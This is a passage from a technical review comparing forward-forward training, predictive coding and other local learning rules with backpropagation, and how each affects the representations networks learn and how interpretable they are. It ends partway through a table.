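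Sparse, class-specific activity may be easier to interpret because there is less overlap to untangle. But a unit that responds to one class may show only that the layer has learned the labels, not how the network recognises the class. *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023) examined this more directly with class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute to a decision. It reports meaningful and complementary features, but such maps are hard to use for a quantitative comparison with backpropagation.

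### What the layers discard

Brenig and Timofte ran the most useful test of what forward-forward networks leave out. They trained networks with four layers of 2,000 units each on a task such as judging how far an image had been rotated. They then froze the weights and trained a linear classifier on the last three layers to name the digit or object. The classifier can succeed only if the network has kept information that the rotation task may not need.

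On MNIST, the forward-forward network was almost as accurate at the rotation task as the backpropagation network (98.6% of test images compared with 99.6%), but its activities retained much less information about which digit was shown, which was not part of the task. The classifier could identify 76.3% of the digits from the forward-forward network's activities, compared with 96.8% from the backpropagation network's.

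The gap was even larger when the task was to reassemble an image cut into four pieces. In that case, the classifier identified 51.2% of the digits, compared with 96.4% for backpropagation. MNIST digits have a black border, and Brenig and Timofte suggest that a network could solve the puzzle from the border and ignore the digit.

A likely reason is that positive and negative images differ only in the label written on them. *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) explains that each layer therefore learns to ignore features that don't correlate with the label.

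Brenig and Timofte also tested the effect of the objective separately from the effect of blocking gradients. They used backpropagation, without blocking gradients, to train networks with either a single goodness objective or one on every layer. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after training on rotation. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Training method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
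|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, cross-entropy | 96.8% | 88.6% | 78.8% | 50.2% |
| Backpropagation, single goodness objective | 96.7% | 88.0% | 78.0% | 52.2% |
| Backpropagation, goodness on every layer | 68.7% | 78.7% | 67.1% | 48.2% |
| Forward-forward | 76.3% | 79.0% | 49.2% | 43.9% |

Goodness by itself does little harm. Most of the damage on MNIST and FashionMNIST comes from demanding it of every layer, and with that demand in place, blocking the gradients makes nothing worse. On SVHN, however, the objective on every layer accounts for only about 12 of the 30 points that forward-forward training loses, and on CIFAR-10 for about 2 of 6. Blocking the gradients presumably accounts for much of the rest. (These fully connected networks overfitted badly on CIFAR-10, so its figures deserve less weight.)

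Sparsity seems to follow from the objective, while on harder images locality also affects how much information a network keeps. Decoding features from a forward-forward network will probably recover less information that is irrelevant to its training task, and failing to decode something wouldn't mean that another network of the same size couldn't represent it.

### The cost of blocking the gradients

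Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, varied locality while keeping the forward-forward objective. They used block-local training on a 12-layer convolutional network, with blocks ranging from a single layer to the whole network.

They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the effective rank of the error signals, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's learning signal varies. If the signal varies equally in k directions and not at all in the others, its effective rank is k.

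| Blocks | Layers per block | Accuracy | Mean effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 | 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Letting gradients cross the whole network recovers almost 26 points of the 33-point accuracy gap between strictly local training and ordinary backpropagation. Most of the increase in effective rank, however, comes in the final step, from a global network with the forward-forward objective to ordinary backpropagation. On this evidence, locality accounts for most of the accuracy loss, while the objective does more to narrow the learning signal. There were only three runs of each version, and the accuracy of the single-block network varied by about 4 points. Merging layers into blocks can also reduce the number of separate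 objectives, and Brenig and Timofte found that this number matters even when gradients flow freely.

Wu and colleagues propose two explanations for the disadvantage. One is that each update to a layer changes the inputs to the next, so later layers learn from inputs that keep changing. In a toy model with 2 to 16 layers, the loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then more slowly as it neared a floor that depended on depth. Their theory gives only an upper bound on this floor, so it can't show that the floor is unavoidable.

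The other explanation is representational collapse, in which deeper layers respond increasingly similarly to all inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that this similarity can grow exponentially with depth, but they assume that the layers' weights are drawn independently at random from one distribution, which may not hold after training. They consider the sparse structure reported by Tosato and colleagues consistent with collapse. Similar responses to images within a category may fit that account, but separate ensembles for different categories don't, because collapse would make the responses to all inputs similar.

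Another experiment tested whether narrow updates cause the poor accuracy. It altered every weight update in a three-layer network to have equal strength in all its directions, while keeping its overall size. This raised forward-forward accuracy from 47.4% to 57.7%, but backpropagation with the same alteration reached 79.0%. Narrow updates therefore explain part of the poor accuracy, but most of the gap with backpropagation has other causes.

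### Successors and their accuracy

*Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) compared Hinton's forward-forward algorithm with a tuned backpropagation baseline on the same fully connected networks and found similar accuracy on two small, simple problems, MNIST and FashionMNIST. Forward-forward took much longer to converge, which also increased the computation it needed.

Chen and colleagues improved the version without labels by changing the negative data. A positive example pairs an image with itself, and a negative example pairs it with a different image. Because both images in a pair pass through the same weights, the network can add them before the first layer. After training, a linear classifier on the frozen network's activities reached 80.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 35.7% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

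Results from 2026 are much better, at least for images:

- *HCL-FF* (2026) reports 91.7% on CIFAR-10 and 70.1% on CIFAR-100. This beats a standard 20-layer residual network trained by backpropagation, but not a wider one with the same number of weights as the forward-forward network.
- *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) used the same eight-layer network and training recipe for both methods. On CIFAR-10, its forward-forward version was 1.94 points behind backpropagation with a classifier at every layer. It reached 48.2% on Tiny ImageNet.
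- *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports 70.8% on CIFAR-100, slightly above its backpropagation baseline of 70.2%. On Tiny ImageNet it was behind, with 50.3% against 54.2%.

The baseline for the CIFAR-100 result is fairly weak, so the result doesn't show that forward-forward training has caught up with backpropagation. *Synthetic Benchmarks* reports 73.2% for backpropagation with a similar eight-layer network. The gap also grows with larger images. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of full-size photographs, the covariance-aware method reached 73.0%, about 14 points below backpropagation. Allowing gradients through blocks of four raised accuracy to 84.0%, but made the training block-local.

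Some of the main reported results also depend on an extra classifier. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) reports its strictly local results separately from those of a classifier trained afterwards on frozen features, which it uses as a test of the representation. It also lists HFF, a method that reached 25.7% on the full ImageNet when trained from scratch. That is far below the roughly 66% that Kerjan and colleagues reached with equilibrium propagation, although the two networks had different architectures.

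Language models show the largest gap. Wu and colleagues trained transformers on web text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Models with 7 million weights reached a perplexity of 516 with forward-forward training and 138 with backpropagation. With 124 million weights, the figures were 258 and 28. The forward-forward models had also stopped improving with size, since one with 51 million weights had already reached 256. Training each layer to predict the next word directly, with its own cross-entropy loss, brought the largest model to 42. Goodness therefore seems a particularly poor objective for language, apart from any harm done by blocking the gradients.

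### A claim about readable neurons

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, make the most direct claim about interpretability. They argue that biologically plausible learning should produce monosemantic neurons, which each respond to one recognisable thing, unlike the neurons in a layer with superposition. They trained three forward-forward layers on top of CLIP, an existing model of images and text.

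Tang and colleagues selected 430 neurons and had a language model describe what each neuron's 20 most activating images had in common. They then used two language models to check whether the description fitted each image, and it did in about 83% of cases. They also report that neurons in deeper layers respond to more abstract features. Their examples include eggnog in the first layer, things that fasten or link in the second, and water in the background in the third.

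This is weak evidence that local learning makes neurons readable. Tang and colleagues chose the neurons partly because CLIP rated their top images as similar, which favours neurons with a clear description. The evidence for an increase in abstraction comes from inspecting examples. The new layers also worked from visual features that CLIP had already learned.

The design also builds in much of the selectivity. Tang and colleagues divide the neurons into groups and use the labels to send each broad category of images to its own group. The groups share no weights, so they are separate small networks. A neuron that processes only one category during training has fewer unrelated things to respond to, whatever the learning rule. Training the same groups on the same objective by backpropagation would show whether locality adds to the selectivity, as that control did for sparsity.

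## If two learning rules give the same updates, can the trained networks differ?

Unlike forward-forward training, the exact versions of predictive coding make the same weight changes as backpropagation, so the trained networks can't differ at all.

### The identity argument

If two copies of a network start with the same weights and are trained on the same examples in the same order, one with exact predictive coding and the other with backpropagation, their weights stay equal throughout training. Each update leaves the weights matching, so the next gradients match too. An optimiser such as Adam doesn't change this, because its running averages depend only on the gradients so far.

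Interpretability methods work on the weights of a trained network, or on the activities those weights produce. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two main approaches. Reverse engineering breaks a network into parts and works out what each part does, while concept-based interpretability starts from a concept and looks for the parts that represent it. Both give the same results for two networks with the same weights. Even a study of how features emerge during training would find no difference, since the weights match at every step.

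Someone who recorded the units' activities during the inference phase could still tell the two methods apart. In the two-weight example, the hidden unit stays at 1 under backpropagation but moves to 3 under the fixed prediction assumption. This would matter to a neuroscientist recording from a brain while it learns, but not to someone examining a finished network.

The argument also assumes that the interpretability method gives repeatable results, which isn't always true. In sparse dictionary learning, a popular method, researchers train a small second network to rebuild a layer's activities from a few directions at a time, chosen from a long list. They hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. But the second network also starts with random weights, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that these affect which directions it finds.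 A researcher could therefore analyse two identical networks and get two different lists of features. Some studies find that groups of directions are more stable than single directions.

### Seed variation as the yardstick

Even exact methods don't give exactly equal weights in practice, because computers round their results and the order of addition can change the sum. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run. Rosenbaum attributes the remaining differences between exact predictive coding and backpropagation to these effects, since two runs of the same algorithm with the same seed differed by a similar amount. He compared the networks' loss and accuracy but not their representations.

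Tiny differences can grow during training. In a linear network with one hidden unit, an input of 1 and a target of 3, gradient descent takes both weights to about 1.73 if they start at 0.001, but to about −1.73 if they start at −0.001. The two trained networks compute the same function, but their hidden units have opposite signs. Comparing individual neurons would make the networks look completely different, while CKA would give a score of 1.

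A plain PCN doesn't follow the gradient exactly, which also makes its weights drift away from backpropagation's. If the same network starts with weights of 1 and 2 and trains in very small steps, backpropagation ends at 1.36 and 2.20, and a plain PCN ends at 1.35 and 2.23. Both networks produce the correct output, so the two rules have found slightly different minima. In this example, changing the starting weights matters far more than changing the learning rule, because backpropagation ends at 2.20 and 1.36 if it starts with weights of 2 and 1.

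A fair comparison of learning rules therefore needs several networks for each rule, trained from different seeds. If backpropagation networks have a similarity score of 0.85 with one another in some layer, a score of 0.85 between a PCN and a backpropagation network is no evidence that the rule matters, but a score of 0.6 would be. Pairing networks that start from the same weights also helps, because it removes much of the variation unrelated to the rule.

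The measure also has to be sensitive enough to detect such differences. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained dictionaries but kept the directions close to their random starting values. These dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so such an evaluation could easily give two networks the same score even if their features were quite different.

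### An ordinary forward pass at test time

When its output isn't fixed to a target, a discriminative PCN settles to its feedforward values, because only those values make every prediction error zero. One forward pass is therefore enough to compute its output for a new input, and any lasting effect of the learning rule must be in the weights.

In *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation*, Cardoni and Leroux (2025) used this equivalence to switch learning rules partway through training. They trained image classifiers by backpropagation, altered the images, and continued training with predictive coding. When they turned the CIFAR-10 images upside down, a small convolutional network reached 87.7% accuracy after fine-tuning with predictive coding and 87.2% with backpropagation. Either rule could fine-tune the weights learned by backpropagation,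 but Cardoni and Leroux didn't examine whether both changed the features in the same way.

The equivalence can fail when a researcher alters an activity inside the network. Take a chain with two hidden units in which the input and all the weights are 1, so every unit has an activity of 1. If the researcher holds the second hidden unit at 0, the first stays at 1 in a forward pass but drops to 0.5 if the network settles, because settling reduces the error the researcher has created at the second unit. Running the PCN as a feedforward network avoids this complication, and there is usually no reason to run it any other way.

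Generative PCNs and Hopfield networks still have to settle into a stable state to produce an output, so they can differ from a feedforward network even if the weights are the same.

### Why superposition should not depend on the rule

Superposition makes networks hard to interpret. The theory of superposition explains it by the features, the size of the layer and the loss, which suggests that a different learning rule would not avoid it.

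Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that squeeze n features into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then try to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error for each feature, weighted by that feature's importance.

Suppose a network has one hidden unit for two equally important features. It could store the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Or it could store both in opposite directions, so that h = x_1 − x_2. When only one feature is present, h is positive for the first and negative for the second, and the corresponding output recovers the feature's value. The method fails only when both are present. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.5 give h = 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3 and 0.

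Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. The average loss is p/3 − p²/4 for storing one feature and p²/3 for storing both in superposition. If each feature is present 10% of the time, superposition lowers the loss from 0.031 to 0.003, a factor of about nine. If both features are always present, it raises the loss from 0.083 to 0.333, a factor of four. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, or about 57%.

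The learning rule doesn't appear in this calculation. Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions between the strategies, both in the calculated losses and in trained networks. With five features of varying importance in two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important when all five were always present. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. In larger networks with equally important features, doubling the number of hidden units doubled the number of features stored.

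In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the loss in a similar model for a family of activation functions. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse. They also concern how low the loss can go, regardless of the training method.

If superposition is the best way to reduce the loss, any learning rule that reduces the loss equally well should produce it. Millidge and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, plain PCNs reach critical points of the same loss that backpropagation reduces, so there is no obvious reason to expect less superposition in them. The argument applies less well to forward-forward networks, because they train on a different loss.

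### Where the superposition argument could fail

The argument assumes that training finds the best solution, or at least that different rules find equally good solutions of the same kind, and neither is certain. For each setting in their two-feature experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest, so they didn't rely on every run finding a good solution. Near a transition such as p = 4/7, two different solutions have almost the same loss, and a slight bias in the learning rule could determine which one the network learns.

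*Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues, who argue that neurons can respond to several unrelated features even in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights, regularisation (a penalty on the weights or activities) or noise can align several features with one neuron early in training, and gradient descent then reinforces the overlap. This overlap depends on the path training takes, so the learning rule could plausibly matter here. A PCN makes different updates early in training, but it isn't clear whether these would lead to more overlap or less.

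Mixed neurons can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a layer's activities can make every neuron respond to several features while the features' directions stay at right angles. For example, if two neurons each respond to a different feature, rotating their activities by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. A learning rule could therefore make individual neurons easier or harder to interpret without changing the amount of superposition. CKA wouldn't detect this change, because rotation doesn't affect the CKA score.

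Elhage and colleagues also caution that, for their toy models, it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Sharkey and colleagues add that the superposition hypothesis may be a practical tool rather than a correct account of how networks store features. The argument is still a good reason not to expect predictive coding to remove superposition, but it can't rule out smaller differences in which features share neurons.

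### How the learning rule changes very wide networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, give a detailed theory of what happens when the updates differ. They consider networks with infinitely wide layers, where the effects of random starting weights average out. Predictive coding isn't one of the methods they compare:

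- Gradient descent uses the gradients from backpropagation.
- Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights. A number ρ between 0 and 1 says how strongly these correlate with the initial forward weights.
- Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through fixed random weights.
- An error-modulated Hebbian rule strengthens connections between units that are active together, and does so more for examples with a larger output error.
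- Gated linear networks use gradient descent but replace the usual nonlinearity with fixed random gates, so they change the architecture more than the learning rule.

The theory follows two kinds of table, called kernels, with an entry for every pair of inputs. The feature kernel Φ_l contains the similarity of the activities in layer l for each pair. CKA compares tables of this kind, so two layers with the same feature kernel have a CKA of 1. The second table, K, is the effective neural tangent kernel. It gives the effect that learning from one input has on the output for another. For each pair of inputs,

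K = Σ G_(l+1) Φ_l, summed over l = 0 to L

where L is now the number of hidden layers, and G_(l+1) measures how well the rule's error signals in layer l+1 agree with the true gradients. (G_(L+1) is 1, because every rule trains the output weights with the true gradient.) The learning rule affects K directly through G, but it affects the feature kernels only if the hidden activities change during training.

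How much they change depends on a setting that Bordelon and Pehlevan call γ_0. When it is close to zero, training is "lazy", meaning that the network fits the data while its hidden activities hardly change. K then stays at its initial value. Every layer contributes fully to K under gradient descent, but feedback alignment multiplies layer l's contribution by ρ^(L−l). With three hidden layers and ρ = 0.5, for example, the factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 from the last hidden layer to the first, and 0.125 for the input. Feedback alignment is the same as gradient descent when ρ = 1. When ρ = 0, it learns only through the output weights, as do direct feedback alignment and the Hebbian rule.

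In lazy training, then, the learning rule can change the function a network learns but not its hidden representations, which stay as they were at random initialisation. This is the clearest case of the learning rule not affecting representations, but it isn't very interesting, because the network hasn't learned any features.

With a larger γ_0, training is "rich" and the hidden activities change. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve this case exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs. They measure how strongly the feature kernel has grown in the direction of the task, meaning how far inputs with similar targets have come to produce similar activities. Call this quantity H. It starts at 1, and if y is the size of the target, gradient descent ends at

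H = √(1 + γ_0² y²)

Feedback alignment ends at H = 1 + a², where a solves ½a³ + (1 + ρ)a = γ_0 y. These formulas give the following values.

| γ_0 y | Gradient descent | Feedback alignment, ρ = 0 | Feedback alignment, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 7.10 | 5.97 |

In the first row, the representations are almost the same because none of the rules has changed them much. In the last row, they differ considerably, although all three networks have learned the task.

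Surprisingly, feedback alignment changes the representation less when its feedback weights start out equal to the forward weights (ρ = 1). Its early learning curve matches that of gradient descent, but the forward weights then change while the feedback weights stay fixed, and the two rules end with different representations. Identical updates at the start of training therefore don't guarantee similar networks at the end, and the argument that identical updates produce identical networks holds only if the updates are equal at every step.

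The Hebbian rule instead makes the entries of the feature kernel larger without aligning them with the task, so most of the useful learning happens in the output weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained nonlinear networks with 2,000 hidden units on ten random inputs. The rules again produced substantially different representations, which their theory predicted accurately. But they implemented the theory only for fully connected networks, and it takes too much computation for realistic datasets.

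In Innocenti and colleagues' theory, the updates of plain PCNs approach the true gradients in suitably scaled wide networks. Feedback alignment's updates don't in the rich regime, where its representations still differ from backpropagation's at infinite width. The differences Bordelon and Pehlevan found are therefore a poor guide to wide PCNs, which should end up much closer to backpropagation. A PCN's representations could still differ from backpropagation's in narrow networks, or when the activities don't have time to settle.

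### Do networks converge on the same features?

Many interpretability researchers suspect that the data, the objective and the architecture largely determine what a network represents. If so, the learning rule would matter little as long as it worked. Elhage and colleagues support a version of this view, describing features as fundamental abstractions of the data that form reliably across models. Their main example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curves at a particular angle and appears in many vision networks. The Platonic representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that large models are converging on a shared representation of the world, even across different architectures and kinds of data.

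In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues noted that "feature" still has no satisfactory formal definition, which makes it hard to say when two networks have the same features. They also pointed out that the features a dictionary finds depend on its training data. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues add that a dictionary can reconstruct a layer's activities accurately without identifying the network's own features. These criticisms weaken the evidence for convergence more than the hypothesis itself, since two different lists of features can describe the same activities.

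A more serious problem here is that nearly all the networks used as evidence for the convergence hypothesis were trained by backpropagation. Curve detectors appear in many architectures, so they don't depend on a particular one, but this doesn't show that they would appear under another learning rule.

Bordelon and Pehlevan take the other position, that the learning rule affects the representations a network learns. They aim partly to help neuroscientists infer the brain's learning rule from changes in its representations, which would be impossible if every successful rule produced the same ones. They also cite a 2020 study by Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, which is more relevant here because it covers predictive coding as well as gradient descent and contrastive Hebbian learning. Cao and colleagues found that in linear networks, hierarchical representations depended strongly on the rule.

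The two positions can be reconciled, because networks could all learn curve detectors and still differ in how strongly they represent each feature or in which features share neurons. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's exact solution, for example, gradient descent and feedback alignment strengthen the same direction in the feature kernel, but by different amounts. Comparing only lists of features might miss this difference, while measuring the geometry of the networks' activities would reveal it.

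## What changes in the representations when only the learning rule is changed?

Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, compared PCNs with ordinary feedforward networks of the same shape. With eight hidden layers, the PCNs merged the separate parts of a class an average of 3.6 layers later than the feedforward networks did. Few other experiments directly compare the geometry of the two kinds of network.

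Shaw and colleagues' main dataset consists of points on a plane. One class fills nine separate discs, and the other fills the area around them. Because the discs share a label, a classifier tends to pull them together as the data pass through its layers. The researchers measured how early this happens.

They trained PCNs of 12 shapes, with 10 to 30 units per hidden layer, using 30 random seeds for each shape. Every network classified at least 99.9% of the test points correctly. For each layer, they linked each point in the disc class to its 14 nearest neighbours and counted the separate pieces. In the original data, the class has nine pieces.

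They then calculated the average depth at which the pieces merge. Suppose the number of pieces falls from 9 to 7 in layer 2, from 7 to 3 in layer 4 and from 3 to 1 in layer 5. The network has lost eight pieces, at an average depth of (2 × 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 5) / 8 = 3.75. The measure ignores any increase in the number of pieces in later layers.

Merging can happen only between layer 1 and layer 9, the output, so a gap of 3.6 layers is large. The PCNs also merged the discs later than the feedforward networks for every shape and nonlinearity tested. Larger PCNs merged them later than smaller ones, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 depending on the nonlinearity.

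Shaw and colleagues also followed images of the digit 0 through PCNs trained on MNIST and again found that separate pieces merged with depth. But they compared PCNs with feedforward networks only on the artificial data, so the 3.6-layer gap comes from a single two-dimensional problem.

### Does local learning cause the delay?

Shaw and colleagues attribute the delay to reconstruction. They argue that a feedforward classifier can discard any distinction that doesn't affect the label, whereas a PCN has to keep enough information to reconstruct its input. In support of this, the PCN designs that merged the discs later also tended to reconstruct inputs more accurately (the rank correlation between depth and reconstruction error was −0.58).

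But having to reconstruct the input is a difference in the objective, not in whether learning is local. A network trained by backpropagation to both classify and reconstruct its input might keep the discs apart for just as long.

It is also unclear whether these PCNs had to reconstruct their input during training. That depends on the direction of their predictions, since only a generative PCN learns to predict its input.

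In the paper's appendix, each layer predicts the one before it, so by the paper's numbering, predictions run from the output to the input. However, the equations come from Whittington and Bogacz's 2017 paper on discriminative networks. According to *Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* (2025), PCNs used for classification have the input at the top layer and infer the label from it. In these networks, "top-down" predictions run from the input to the label.

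Shaw and colleagues' input reconstructions also suggest a discriminative network. They fix the label, start from a random input and adjust it to lower the energy, and report that one label can lead to many different inputs. This is possible in a discriminative PCN because many inputs can produce the same label, whereas in a purely generative one, fixing the label and reducing every prediction error to zero would determine a single input.

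The paper also does not specify whether the activities came from a forward pass or from settling. The choice wouldn't matter in a discriminative PCN with a free output, but with a generative PCN, the comparison would involve two kinds of computation as well as two sets of weights. If the label was fixed during settling, it would also have influenced the activities directly.

If the networks were discriminative, uneven learning across the layers could explain the delay better than reconstruction does. In Li's 20-layer networks, standard predictive coding barely changed the early layers, which mostly passed their input along. If the same happened in Shaw and colleagues' networks, the discs would stay apart until the last few layers because the earlier layers had learned little.

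Researchers could test this by training the feedforward networks with backpropagation while keeping their early layers almost fixed. If these networks also merged the discs late, weak early learning would be enough to explain the result. Locality in general does not explain the weak early learning, because Li's PC-PC method uses only predictive coding and still updates all 20 layers.

A later merger might help someone interpret the network, since they could look for subgroups of a class in deeper layers. But merging doesn't necessarily destroy information, because two discs that touch count as one piece even if a simple classifier could still tell most of their points apart. Training such a classifier on each layer to identify which disc a point came from would show more directly what information that layer retains.

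### How far training moves each layer

Li also measured how much training changed the representations in each hidden layer, using CKA to compare the activities before and after. A lower score means a larger change. All the activities came from forward passes, so the topology study's uncertainty about settling doesn't arise here.

PC-PC and PC-BP, the two methods that settle the layers at group boundaries first, had lower scores than standard predictive coding on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Li takes this as evidence that standard predictive coding learns weak features, much as in the "lazy" training that Bordelon and Pehlevan describe.

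On CIFAR-10, the methods with lower scores were also more accurate, so their representations may have changed more only because they had learned more. This explanation is less likely on MNIST, where all the predictive coding methods reached between 96.9% and 98.1% accuracy. The order of settling therefore probably affects how much the representations change.

We can't tell from this whether PCNs and backpropagation networks end up with different representations, because Li reports no such CKA scores for backpropagation. Those scores wouldn't be enough anyway, since two networks could move equally far from their starting points and end up with either similar or very different features. Comparing the trained networks with each other would be more informative.

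The scores are also less precise than they might seem, because each one comes from only 100 images and each layer has 500 units. Two layers with unrelated random activities would score about 0.83 with 100 images, compared with about 0.05 with 10,000. The bias is smaller for real activities, which vary in fewer directions, but it could differ between methods.

Li did include backpropagation in another test, of how similar the weight updates were from one layer to the next. They were more similar under backpropagation than under any version of predictive coding. Li suggests that predictive coding encourages different layers to learn different things. But the backpropagation networks used cross-entropy loss and the PCNs used squared error, which could account for some of the difference. Li also warns that when updates are close to zero, as many were under standard predictive coding, a low similarity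 score doesn't mean that they point in different directions.

### Identifying the rule from a network's statistics

If learning rules leave different traces in a network, we should be able to identify the rule from measurements of the network. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* by training 1,056 networks with four methods. Two methods, Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum (which follows a running average of the gradients), use backpropagation. The other two are feedback alignment and information alignment. In information alignment, the feedback weights change during training, partly by a Hebbian rule.

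For each learning method, Nayebi and colleagues trained networks of ten designs on several image and sound tasks, with three batch sizes and different random seeds. None of the networks used predictive coding. At regular intervals, they recorded simple statistics, such as the mean, variance and median, of each layer's weights, its activities and how strongly its outputs responded to small changes in its inputs. They then trained classifiers to identify the learning method from these statistics.

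The best classifier, a random forest, rarely confused any of the four methods, whereas guessing would be right 25% of the time. It did almost as well on network designs not used in its training. The classifiers confused momentum with Adam more often than feedback alignment with information alignment. This makes sense because momentum and Adam follow the same gradients and differ mainly in how they set the size of each step.

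The median of the weights was the most useful statistic overall, and measures of total size were the most useful activity statistics. Nayebi and colleagues warn against reading too much into these rankings, because their method of calculating importance is biased toward certain kinds of variable.

On ImageNet, the classifiers easily separated networks trained with momentum from networks trained with information alignment, even though the two groups reached similar accuracy. So the classifiers were not just detecting how well each network performed, and learning rules can leave traces beyond their effect on accuracy.

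But these traces don't have to involve the features that interpretability researchers look for. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next changes the size of the weights and activities but not the network's output or the CKA score. A classifier could use this difference in size to tell two networks apart even if their features were the same.

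The classifiers also had records from throughout training, whereas an interpretability researcher usually has only the finished network. Averaging each statistic over training made the linear classifier worse, so some of the information was in how the statistics changed. Nayebi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which average activity from the visual cortex of adult monkeys wasn't enough to distinguish many types of learning rule, even for a fixed architecture.

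They recommend that neuroscientists who want to identify the brain's learning rule record the activity of several hundred neurons at widely spaced times during learning. In their simulations, activity was a more reliable guide to the learning rule than connection strengths when measurements were noisy or covered only a small sample of the network.

*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) calculates how supervised learning and reinforcement learning should each change a network's hidden activity, then checks which prediction better matches the observed change. In a simulated linear network, this method identified the right rule as long as the weights carrying the error feedback differed enough from the output weights.

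PCNs would be worth adding to either test. No classifier could distinguish exact predictive coding from backpropagation, but a plain PCN might be easy to identify if it is narrow and much harder if it is wide and suitably scaled.

A learning rule may change a network's representations without changing how the network solves its task. In *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, McMahan, Kleinman and Kao (2021) studied recurrent networks trained on decision-making tasks. They found that the learning rule affected the representations but not the attractor structure, which is the arrangement of stable states that the activity settles into. Comparing representations can therefore make two networks look more different than comparing how they reach their decisions would.

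### Generalisation with incomplete gradients

Networks trained with different rules can fit the training data about equally well but perform differently on new data. Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) found this in recurrent networks. In *Beyond accuracy*, they compared backpropagation through time with three more biologically plausible rules, keeping the data, objective and architecture the same. These three rules approximate the gradient by ignoring some of the paths through which a weight affects later activity.

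The three tasks were classifying MNIST digits presented as a sequence, generating a pattern, and judging whether two stimuli match when a delay separates them. Training accuracy was mostly similar for all the rules. But the gap between training and test accuracy was larger with the approximate rules, and it varied more from run to run.

Liu and colleagues connect this to the sharpness of the minima, or how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from them. The loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for training data, and at a sharp minimum that small difference can raise the error a lot. The approximate rules tended to reach sharper minima, which were loosely associated with larger generalization gaps.

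A proof for a simplified case limits how sharp a minimum training can settle in under each rule. With learning rate η, the limit is 1/η for backpropagation through time and 1/(|ρ|η) for an approximate rule, where ρ is how far the approximate update moves along the true gradient, as a fraction of the full gradient step. In the experiments, ρ was between 0.02 and 0.3, which makes the limit about 3 to 50 times higher at the same learning rate. The higher limit allows sharper minima but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

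Backpropagation through time, run with its steps shortened by the same fraction, reached similarly sharp minima and also generalised worse. This control suggests that the shorter steps, rather than the use of local information, cause most of the difference.

Raising the learning rate of the approximate rules doesn't fix the problem, because it also enlarges the error in their updates at right angles to the gradient. If ρ is 0.1, a learning rate ten times higher restores the progress along the gradient but makes this error ten times larger. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the numbers in the network quickly grew too large for the computer to handle.

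These results may not carry over to PCNs, which weren't part of the comparison. Near a perfect fit, a linear PCN with one output makes almost the same updates as backpropagation, but s times smaller, where s measures how strongly the hidden layers can change the output. At the same learning rate, the PCN could therefore settle in minima about s times as sharp, but a higher learning rate should remove most of the difference. Researchers who use the same learning rate for both methods could easily mistake a difference in step size for an effect of predictive coding.

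### What a clean test needs

The table compares the four main studies on the conditions that a clean test of the learning rule should meet. Each study used the same architectures for all the methods it compared.

| Study | Includes PCNs | Same objective | Similar accuracy | Repeated with different seeds | Compares with untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Yes | 30 per version | No |
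| Li | Yes | Not for backpropagation | On MNIST only | 5 per version | Only as the starting point for CKA |
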